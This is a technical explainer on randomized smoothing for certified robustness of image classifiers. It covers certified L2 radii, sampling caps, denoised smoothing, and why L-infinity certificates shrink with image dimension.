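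The resulting classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. It labels everything on the near side (a half-space) "panda" and everything on the far side with the other label. As in the previous section, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so for 99% of the original cloud to fall on the near side, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 0.58$ from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$.

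Moving the input by $\delta$ brings it closer to the wall by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of "panda" votes is then

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and this stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For the example, the formula gives these worst cases:

| Length of the perturbation | Smallest possible share of "panda" votes |
|---|---|
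| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 77% |
| 0.58 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 19% |

With more than two labels, the proof also needs an upper bound on the share of the runner-up, label B. By the same argument, in the worst case B's region lies beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift, and its share rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Label A is guaranteed to keep its lead until the two worst-case shares meet, at $\|\delta\|_2 = R$.

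Ford and colleagues used the short formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Small regions of error made their estimate too large, but those regions do not invalidate a certificate, because a certificate covers the vote's answer and not the network's answer to a single image.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with the previous section, where a vote could not undo any adversarial example behind a flat boundary. If the boundary in the panda example is flat, it lies 0.58 away, so no adversarial example is closer than that. If an attacker does find one at a distance of 0.2, at least 94% of its noisy copies are still labelled "panda", so the vote corrects it, and the adversarial region around it must be small or thin.

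### Why the guaranteed region is a ball

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than $R$, the half-space classifier fits the observed votes and changes its answer, and the real base classifier might behave the same way.

The radius depends on the length of $\delta$ but not its direction, because the Gaussian noise is spread equally in all directions. The region the votes can guarantee is therefore exactly an L2 ball, and sparse and dense perturbations of the same L2 length get the same guarantee. Other kinds of noise give regions of other shapes, which a later section covers.

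Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same votes. For a 99% vote share at $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula behind PixelDP gives a radius of 0.14 instead of 0.58.

For a linear classifier, smoothing leaves the answers unchanged, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. In the four-value classifier from the first section, the original input lies 0.3/2 = 0.15 from the boundary. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the winning share is $\Phi(0.6) = 73\%$, and the certified radius is $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the share falls to $\Phi(0.3) = 62\%$, but the radius is still $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$.

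An L2 radius doesn't distinguish between changes of the same length. In the same example, the dense and sparse changes both have an L2 length of 0.2, so the certificate covers neither, although only the dense one flips the answer.

### How to certify one image

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

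1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true share, using a standard confidence interval for proportions. The bound may be too high with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

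The second step needs new copies because a label that wins a small sample often does so partly by chance, and reusing the same votes would overstate its share. If the first 100 copies produce the wrong candidate, its share in the larger sample will almost always be below one half, and the procedure abstains.

The procedure also counts all the remaining votes for a single rival, which gives $p_B = 1 - p_A$. Cohen and colleagues found that this loses little, because most of those votes usually went to one label.

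Suppose the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "panda" at $\sigma = 0.25$. The observed share is 0.99, but the lower bound on the true share is 0.989. The certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.29 = 0.57$, slightly below the 0.58 for a true share of exactly 0.99.

Suppose instead that all 100,000 copies are labelled "panda". The true share could still be a little below 1, and the tightest lower bound for $n$ unanimous votes is $0.001^{1/n}$, which is 0.99993 here. The radius is $0.25 \times 3.81 = 0.95$. No image can get a larger one at this noise level and sample size, even if the base classifier labels every possible input "panda" and the true radius is infinite. Larger samples raise the cap very slowly:

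| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

The failure probability applies to each image separately, so the expected number of false certificates on a test set of 500 images is at most 0.5. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns a measured certified accuracy into a lower bound with its own confidence level. It lowers a measured 49% on 500 images to about 48%.

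Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies of the image. The prediction procedure returns the winning label only if its lead over the runner-up is too large to attribute to chance. With 100 votes split between two labels, a failure probability of 0.001 requires a split of at least 67 to 33. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over that range, because most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the full vote got wrong.

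An attacker can exploit abstention even inside the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that label A would win an unlimited vote, but near the edge of the radius A may win by very little. An attacker can look for a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie. A small sample will then often be inconclusive, and the system may return no label rather than a wrong one.

### How much noise to use

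A larger $\sigma$ multiplies the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. An ordinary network has never seen images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network on noisy images for each level. Certified accuracy was highest when the training noise matched the noise in the vote, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. Their 2019 results on 500 ImageNet images were:

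| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 0.95 at the lowest noise level, 1.91 at the middle one and 3.81 at the highest. The paper's summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under $\sigma = 0.5$, but that radius is above the 1.91 cap for that level, and the paper's full results list the 19% under $\sigma = 1.0$.

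Certifying an image at radius 0.5 requires a vote share of at least $\Phi(0.5/\sigma)$, which is 97.7% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 84.1% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 69.1% at $\sigma = 1.0$. More noise lowers the required share, but in these experiments it lowered the network's accuracy faster, so the lowest noise level was best at radius 0.5.

The formula for $R$ does not contain the number of pixels, but high-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can take twice the noise and look the same after averaging, which doubles the certified radius. The gain is smaller than it seems, because changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a perturbation twice as long when there are four times as many pixels.

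Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, and one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares and correcting its predictions with held-out data so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network as linear near each image and uses that approximation to calculate the effect of the noise, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

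### The gap between certificates and attacks

A certificate gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest successful perturbation. Cohen and colleagues tested this by attacking their smoothed ImageNet classifier at $\sigma = 0.25$ with a version of PGD. For each image with a certified radius $R$, they searched for a perturbation that changed the vote's answer. They found one within $1.5R$ for 17% of images and within $2R$ for 53%. With a linear classifier, a perfect attack would succeed on every image just beyond $R$.

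The failed attacks do not prove that the other images were safe, because a stronger attack might have succeeded. But an example from Cohen and colleagues proves that the true radius can be much larger than the certified one. Their classifier takes a single number and returns one label on an interval around zero and another label everywhere else. With $\sigma = 1$ and an interval from −0.613 to 0.613, the outer label wins 54% of the votes at zero, so the certified radius is only 0.1. Moving the input in either direction leaves fewer noisy copies inside the interval, so the outer label wins by more. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the same answer for every input, but the votes at zero are not enough to prove this.

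Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, trace part of the gap to the statistical procedure. The usual procedure abstains whenever the winning label has less than half the votes. But if the winner has 45%, the runner-up has 15% and the rest are spread over other labels, the full formula with both $p_A$ and $p_B$ still gives a radius of $0.46\sigma$.

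The full formula is harder to use because any label might be the true runner-up, so the procedure has to bound many labels' shares of the vote at once. Splitting a failure probability of 0.001 evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 labels leaves one in a million for each, which makes every bound looser. Some earlier work split it between only two labels, but Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample showing that this is invalid. Their method uses a first sample to put rarely chosen labels into a single group, so it needs far fewer bounds.

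The gap remains even with better statistics, because the proof has to cover classifiers that switch abruptly from one label to another, while a network trained on noisy images tends to change its scores gradually near real images. Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius by also assuming a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. This assumption is hard to check, because computing a neural network's exact constant is intractable and the bounds that are quick to compute can be extremely loose. The 2019 theorem needs no such check, which is part of its appeal.

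### Better base classifiers

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so most of the progress since 2019 has come from finding classifiers that are more accurate on noisy images. Training on noisy images teaches a network to label each noisy copy correctly, and later methods train for the result of the vote. SmoothAdv (2019) trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, MACER (2020) trains the network to increase the certified radius directly, and Consistency (2020) trains it to give the same prediction across noisy copies of an image.

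*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) compares the published results of these methods on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 56% for SmoothAdv, 57% for MACER and 49% for Cohen and colleagues. At radius 3.0, the figures were 20%, 14% and 12%.

Many papers on training summarise their results as an average certified radius over the test set, which can mislead. Because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds $0.76\sigma$ to its radius, while raising another's from 50% to 60% adds only $0.25\sigma$. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that existing training methods raised the average by improving easy images while consistently making the classifier less robust on hard ones. They reached the best average on CIFAR-10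 with strategies such as discarding hard training images. Certified accuracy at several radii is harder to inflate this way.

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier. It adds the noise as usual, removes most of it with a separate denoising model, and gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because it applies to any function from inputs to labels, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

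Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their training already covers a wide range of noise levels. At step $t$, the model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus noise with variance $1 - \alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is a known constant. The defense therefore picks the step at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

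then scales the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and asks the model for its best estimate of the clean image in one go. Running all the remaining steps would be far slower, and it also gave lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds new noise and so destroys information about the original image.

The system used publicly available models without retraining them. Its classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.6% on its own. With the noise and the denoiser in front of the classifier, the system certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0, the system certified 13.1%, while the best specially trained system certified 23.4%.

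Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) explain this weakness in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, and the cleaned image differs from the original by the estimation error multiplied by the noise level. At high noise levels, the classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. They use a PGD-like search to find the noise that most fools the classifier after the noisy image is cleaned, then fine-tune the classifier on those cleaned images.

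Their ImageNet results are the highest among the methods in this section. Each cell of the table gives certified accuracy, followed by the clean accuracy of the same system:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 64% (79%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 56% (79%) |
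| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 29% (68%) |

The most recent column uses 100 images, so chance could move a figure such as 74% by about nine points in either direction. The lead at radius 0.5 is well within that margin, but the lead at radius 1.5 is not. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000. At $\sigma = 1.0$ this caps the radius at 3.20, and an image reaches 3.0 only if at most three of the 10,000 copies get a different label.

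On CIFAR-10, the 2019 system certified 43% of images at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0. Carlini and colleagues now certify 65.5% at radius 0.5, using a fine-tuned classifier and extra training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues now certify 46.6% at radius 1.0 with a different classifier and without the extra data.

Certification with diffusion models takes a lot of computation. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, found that a method with many denoising steps took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image using 10,000 noisy copies. Their alternative trains one network to give matching internal representations to clean and noisy versions of the same image, then fine-tunes it to output labels directly. It raised certified accuracy over Carlini and colleagues' method by 5.3% on average across radii and by up to 11.6% at larger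 radii, with 85 times less computation on average.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

Every result so far uses one noise level for all images, but the level that gives the largest radius varies by image. One image might get a radius of 1.6 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and none at 0.25 or 1.0, while another gets 0.3 or 0.4 at any of the three. Picking the best level for each input invalidates the proof, because an attacker's perturbation might change which level the system picks.

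*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that the noise level may vary between inputs as long as it is constant near the input being certified. If every input within a distance $R_\sigma$ of $x$ gets the same noise level as $x$, the system behaves within that distance like one with a fixed noise level. The usual certificate then applies, so the answer is constant within the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and the usual radius.

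To obtain $R_\sigma$, Sun and colleagues also apply smoothing to the choice of noise level. A separate network chooses a level for each noisy copy of the image, a vote over these choices sets the level, and the usual procedure certifies how far the image can move without changing it. A second vote, at the chosen level, then picks the label. The total failure probability of 0.001 is split evenly between the two votes. On CIFAR-10, the two stages took 22.6 seconds per image with 10,000 noisy copies, against 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

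Sun and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, Multiscale (2024), which tries several fixed noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate. On ImageNet, their method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, against 55.8% for Multiscale, and 48.0% at radius 1.0, against 41.0%. At radius 2.0 it certified fewer images than Multiscale, 17.0% against 25.2%.

The comparison with fixed noise levels is less flattering:

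| ImageNet system | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image from 0.5 and 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than choosing a level for each image, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier and the fixed-level systems used it without fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, their method beat the best fixed level only at radii of 1.75 and above. Their method gives a defender one system that does fairly well across the whole range, which is useful when the size of the perturbations isn't known in advance. On these ImageNet figures, a defender with a specific L2 limit in mind still does better with a noise level tuned to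 that limit.

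## Why do small changes to every pixel escape the guarantee?

A certificate from Gaussian noise covers every perturbation up to some L2 length. How large a change that allows at each pixel depends on how many values the attacker changes. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1.0 that changes $k$ values equally can change each one by $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the full brightness range:

| Values changed | Change to each, in brightness steps out of 255 |
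|---|---|
| 1 | 255 |
| 10 | 80.6 |
| 100 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 |
| 3,072 (a whole CIFAR-10 image) | 4.6 |
| 150,528 (a whole 224 by 224 ImageNet image) | 0.66 |

An 8-bit image cannot store a change of 0.66 steps, because its values change only in whole steps. Raising every value of an ImageNet photograph by one step gives a perturbation of length 1.52, which exceeds a radius of 1.0.

The longest perturbation within an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ changes all $d$ input values by $\epsilon$ and has an L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A certificate needs an L2 radius of at least $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ to cover the whole budget, so an L2 radius of $R$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$.

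The next table lists common L-infinity budgets with the certified accuracy at a nearby L2 radius. The CIFAR-10 radius is the smallest published one that covers the whole budget, while the ImageNet radii fall just short. The CIFAR-10 figures come from *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), and the ImageNet figures are Hedayatnia and colleagues' results from the previous section.

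| Change to every value | L2 length on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy nearby | L2 length on ImageNet | Certified accuracy nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 77.5% at radius 0.25 | 1.52 | 56% at radius 1.5 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 67.9% at radius 0.5 | 3.04 | 29% at radius 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 42.1% at radius 1.0 | 6.09 | 0% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 21.1% at radius 2.0 | 12.17 | 0% |

The zeros result from the sampling cap. At $\sigma = 1.0$, the highest noise level in those ImageNet tests, 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 3.81. Reaching 12.17 with that many votes would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

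### Would a different noise do better?

Noise drawn uniformly from a cube performs worse than Gaussian noise against L-infinity perturbations, even though the perturbations an L-infinity budget allows also form a cube. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms.

Suppose each value of a CIFAR-10 image gets noise drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and an attacker raises every value by 8/255. The ranges of each noisy value before and after the attack overlap by 96.9%. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the overlap for the whole image is the product of the overlaps for each value. With 3,072 values, that is $0.969^{3072}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The noisy copies of the original and attacked images therefore barely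 overlap, so the classifier's votes on the first guarantee nothing about its votes on the second. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation leaves an overlap of 0.26%, which is still far too little for a guarantee.

Blum and colleagues proved that every noise distribution has this problem. Their three-step proof assumes a noise distribution that guarantees, for every possible base classifier, that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer when the winning label leads by more than $\delta$.

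First, the noise distributions around the original input $x$ and the attacked input $x+v$ must overlap by at least $1-\delta$. Otherwise, the probability of some region of the input space would be more than $\delta$ higher under the first distribution than under the second. An adversary could use that region to build a base classifier whose winning label leads by more than $\delta$ at $x$ but has no lead at $x+v$.

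Second, noise whose distribution barely changes when shifted by a distance $\ell$ must be spread over a much longer distance. Blum and colleagues divide the line along the shift into intervals of length $\ell$ and show that each contains at most a fraction $\delta$ of the noise's probability. If $\delta = 0.1$, the noise must cover at least ten intervals, so its standard deviation in that direction is at least about $3\ell$.

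Third, an L-infinity cube extends far in many perpendicular directions. Its corners lie at a distance $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. In four dimensions, the corners with signs (+,+,+,+), (+,−,+,−), (+,+,−,−) and (+,−,−,+) are all perpendicular to each other, and in $d$ dimensions there are always at least $d/2$ perpendicular corner directions. The noise has to spread over a distance proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ along each one. By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared length is at least the sum of the squares along these directions, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2 d^2$, or $\epsilon^2 d$ for each of the $d$ values.

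Blum and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for every norm with $p \geq 2$. Let $s$ be the typical size of the noise on one value, meaning the square root of the average squared noise. Then

$$s \geq \frac{\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\delta}}{28.3\,\delta}\; d^{1/2-1/p}$$

For a fixed L2 radius, the noise on each value can stay constant as the image dimension $d$ grows. For a fixed L-infinity radius, it must grow like $\sqrt{d}$, so a fixed noise level $\sigma$ can certify an L-infinity radius of at most a constant times $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Blum and colleagues also show that at least 99% of the values must carry noise that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so a designer cannot confine the extra noise to a few unimportant pixels.

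Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor. That factor may be large. For an ImageNet image, a budget of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.61, while Gaussian smoothing needs about 18. Blum and colleagues did not try to tighten their constants, so the theorem shows how the required noise grows with image size but does not resolve the gap of about 30 times at any particular size.

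Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, shows what goes wrong when a designer fits the noise to the norm. Hayes used a family of distributions whose density falls off as $e^{-|z/\sigma|^p}$. With $p=2$ this is Gaussian noise, and larger values of $p$ give a flatter top and steeper sides. For the L4 norm, the cost of shifting the noise by $v$, measured by a standard distance between distributions (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), is

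$$\frac{\|v\|_4^4}{\sigma^4} + 2.03\,\frac{\|v\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term depends only on the L4 norm, as the designer intended. The second depends on the L2 norm, and $\|v\|_2^2$ can be as large as $\sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_4^2$. If 99% of the votes go to one label, the first term alone would allow an L4 radius of $1.13\sigma$, but both terms together allow only $0.12\sigma$ on CIFAR-10 and $0.045\sigma$ on ImageNet. Hayes cites Kumar and colleagues, who used the same family of noise and found that the radius shrinks as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$, which matches Blum and colleagues' rate.

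### What the theorems assume

All of these results concern certificates that use only the vote shares and so must hold for any base classifier with those shares. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the most general version. Blum and colleagues assume that every input gets noise from the same distribution, while Yang and colleagues let the noise vary with the input in any way, so choosing it separately for each image does not help.

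Suppose a smoothing method is both robust and useful. Robust means that a label with a large enough share of the votes keeps at least half of them after any perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$. Useful means that for any two inputs at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, some base classifier gets clearly different vote shares on them. Under these conditions, $\epsilon$ can be at most a constant times $d^{1/p-1/2}$ for norms with $p$ above 2. For the L1 and L2 norms, the limit is a constant, so those radii cannot grow with image size either.

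The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to a probability distribution over noisy inputs, and tests whether distances between these distributions can match distances between inputs. Changing each of an input's $d$ values by 1, with random signs, takes $d$ steps of length 1 but ends only 1 away from the start under the L-infinity norm. When distance is measured between probability distributions, the distance covered by many such random steps typically grows at least like the square root of their number. The two distances therefore differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which no choice of noise removes.

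The usefulness condition, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, is rather strict for photographs. Two images that differ in a single value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are a distance of 1 apart in the L-infinity norm, so the condition rules out any noise strong enough to hide one pixel. But a network can recognise pandas without relying on any particular pixel, so the whole argument is open to the objection that its condition is stricter than classification requires.

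### Do larger images tolerate enough extra noise?

Larger images can also tolerate more noise, because a network can average neighbouring pixels. As the previous section showed, doubling an image's width and height doubles the noise it can tolerate, but also doubles $\sqrt{d}$. In this ideal case the two effects cancel, so the certified L-infinity radius stays the same at every resolution.

An experiment that Blum and colleagues designed to check their own theorem also tests this. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 48 and 64, and raised the noise level in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy were similar at all three sizes. As they concluded, this supports a radius proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. Quadrupling the number of pixel values also did not noticeably lower the certified L-infinity accuracy, because the networks tolerated the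 extra noise.

Enlarging a small image adds pixels without adding detail, so this test is the most favourable one for the objection. Results on real datasets support it less. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 system certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.5, which covers changes of up to 2.3/255 to every pixel value. Covering the same change on ImageNet takes a radius of 3.5, and the system certified only 12% of ImageNet images at 3.0. Part of the difference arises because ImageNet has 1,000 labels and CIFAR-10 has ten. Still, the objection requires networks to tolerate seven times as much noise on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and they did not.

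The theorems are therefore correct about the noise, but they don't imply that certified accuracy must collapse as images grow. How much accuracy remains depends on how redundant the pixels are. Even when redundancy fully offsets the loss, L-infinity certificates on large images are only as good as those on small images, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already low at 8/255.

### Uncertified inputs may still be robust

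A network without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof must hold for the worst base classifier with the same vote shares. For an L-infinity budget, the worst case is a flat boundary that is equally sensitive to every input value. The attacker's best perturbation is then perpendicular to the boundary, and the smallest change per value that reaches it is exactly $R/\sqrt{d}$. If the boundary's weights were drawn from a normal distribution instead, the attacker would need changes about 1.25 times as large, and if one value carried all the weight, the L-infinity distance would be $R$.

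Despite its proven handicap in this norm, smoothing had the best certificates in 2020 at the very small budget of 2/255 per value. Blum and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at this budget, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The best earlier smoothing result was 60.8%, and the methods without smoothing in their comparison certified between 45.9% and 54.0%. Blum and colleagues considered all of these figures too low for security-critical uses.

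The CIFAR-10 system in the table above has a certified accuracy of 21.1% at radius 2.0, slightly beyond the 1.74 needed to cover a budget of 8/255. This is far below the 75.28% robust accuracy that the best adversarially trained model in the first section kept at the same budget. However, the first figure is a lower bound for a smoothed model and the second is an upper bound for a different model, so the difference doesn't measure how vulnerable smoothed models are. Measuring that requires attacking the smoothed classifier itself within the L-infinity budget, with gradients averaged over the noise. Blum and colleagues' percentages don't measure it either, because they are also certificates.

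### Splitting the image in two

Yang and colleagues point out that a method could get around their theorem by collecting more information than vote shares. One such algorithm existed in 2020, but it was about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling as another possible solution, which also needs more computation, and notes that researchers had analysed the problem of dimension in depth but done little to fix it. Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the number of dimensions before adding the noise.

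Xia and colleagues reduce the dimension by splitting each image into two smaller ones. (Their method has the same name as Sun and colleagues' in the previous section, which picks a noise level for each image, but the two are unrelated.) They divide the image into blocks of two by two pixels. One sub-image keeps the pixels on one diagonal of every block, and the other sub-image keeps the rest. Each gets its own Gaussian noise and its own classifier, and the label with the highest combined vote share wins. If the winning label's shares are $p^l$ and $p^r$, the certified L2 radius for the whole image is

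$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p^l) + \Phi^{-1}(p^r)\right)$$

When both shares equal $p$, this radius is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, or about 1.41 times the ordinary radius. To overturn the combined vote, the attacker must push the two sub-images by distances that add up to at least $2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The smallest perturbation that does this pushes each sub-image half that distance. The sub-images share no pixels, so the two pushes are perpendicular, and their combined length is $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of either one.

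Each classifier sees only half of the pixels, so its vote share is usually lower, which offsets the gain from the extra factor. For a linear classifier with equal weight on both halves, the two effects cancel exactly. Each half lies only $1/\sqrt{2}$ times as far from its boundary as the whole image does, so the formula gives the same radius as ordinary smoothing. Any improvement has to come from redundancy in the image, as in a photograph, where half the pixels contain nearly all of the content.

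Xia and colleagues tested both versions with three ways of preparing the classifier. These are the certified accuracies at radius 0.5, using the better of the split method's two noise settings:

| Preparation | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, split | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 42.4% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| Consistency training | 57.2% | 59.2% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
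| Diffusion denoising | 57.8% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 53.4% |

The split version was also better at most other radii. Its largest apparent advantage, at radius 2.0, is an artefact of the noise levels tested. Xia and colleagues ran ordinary smoothing only at noise levels up to 0.5, where sampling caps the certified radius at 1.91, so it scores 0% at 2.0. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images at that radius with $\sigma = 1.0$, close to the 21.0% that the split method reached with the same kind of training.

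Xia and colleagues present their method as a remedy for an L2 radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, a result they take from Wu and colleagues (2021). The radius shrinks this way only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as images grow. With a fixed noise level per value, the total length grows like $\sqrt{d}$ and cancels the factor, as in Cohen and colleagues' formula, which does not contain $d$. The split method also certifies L2 distances, so its L-infinity radius still comes from dividing the L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$. On ImageNet, the L2 radius of 0.5 in the table covers a change of only 0.33 steps to every value.

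### Hiding the irrelevant pixels

A second approach uses the L-infinity limit. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ cannot move unused budget from one pixel to another. If the defense discards most of the pixels, the attacker loses the effect of changing them.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents a system built on this idea. The system first adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the image, and a network uses the noisy image to produce a mask $w$, which gives every value a weight between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2\,\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. Finally, it averages the two noisy versions, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and passes the result to the classifier.

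The more the mask hides, the less noise the second step needs. Masking is safe because the mask depends only on the noisy image, and differential privacy has a rule for adding up what several noisy steps reveal. Lyu and colleagues use that rule to prove an L-infinity radius of

$$r = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{d\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\right)}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

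This equals the ordinary radius for a single noise level $\sigma$ with $1/\sigma^2 = 1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2$. In the experiments, both steps used $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the mask hides nothing, averaging the two versions leaves noise of exactly $\sigma$, so the extra step does not weaken the certificate. If the mask keeps one ninth of the values, the noise on those values falls to about $0.45\sigma$, and the same votes give the same guarantee.

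The formula still contains the factor $\sqrt{d}$, so the method does not contradict the impossibility theorems. It raises the vote shares by giving the classifier a cleaner view of the part of the image that matters. It does not work against an L2 attacker, who could concentrate the whole perturbation on the pixels that the mask keeps.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method by placing CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. The background adds dimensions without adding any information about the label. These are clean accuracies at $\sigma = 0.5$, measured on 200 test images:

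| Width of the whole picture | Ordinary smoothing | With the adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| 48 | 64.3% | 66.0% |
| 64 | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| 96 | 56.6% | 69.8% |

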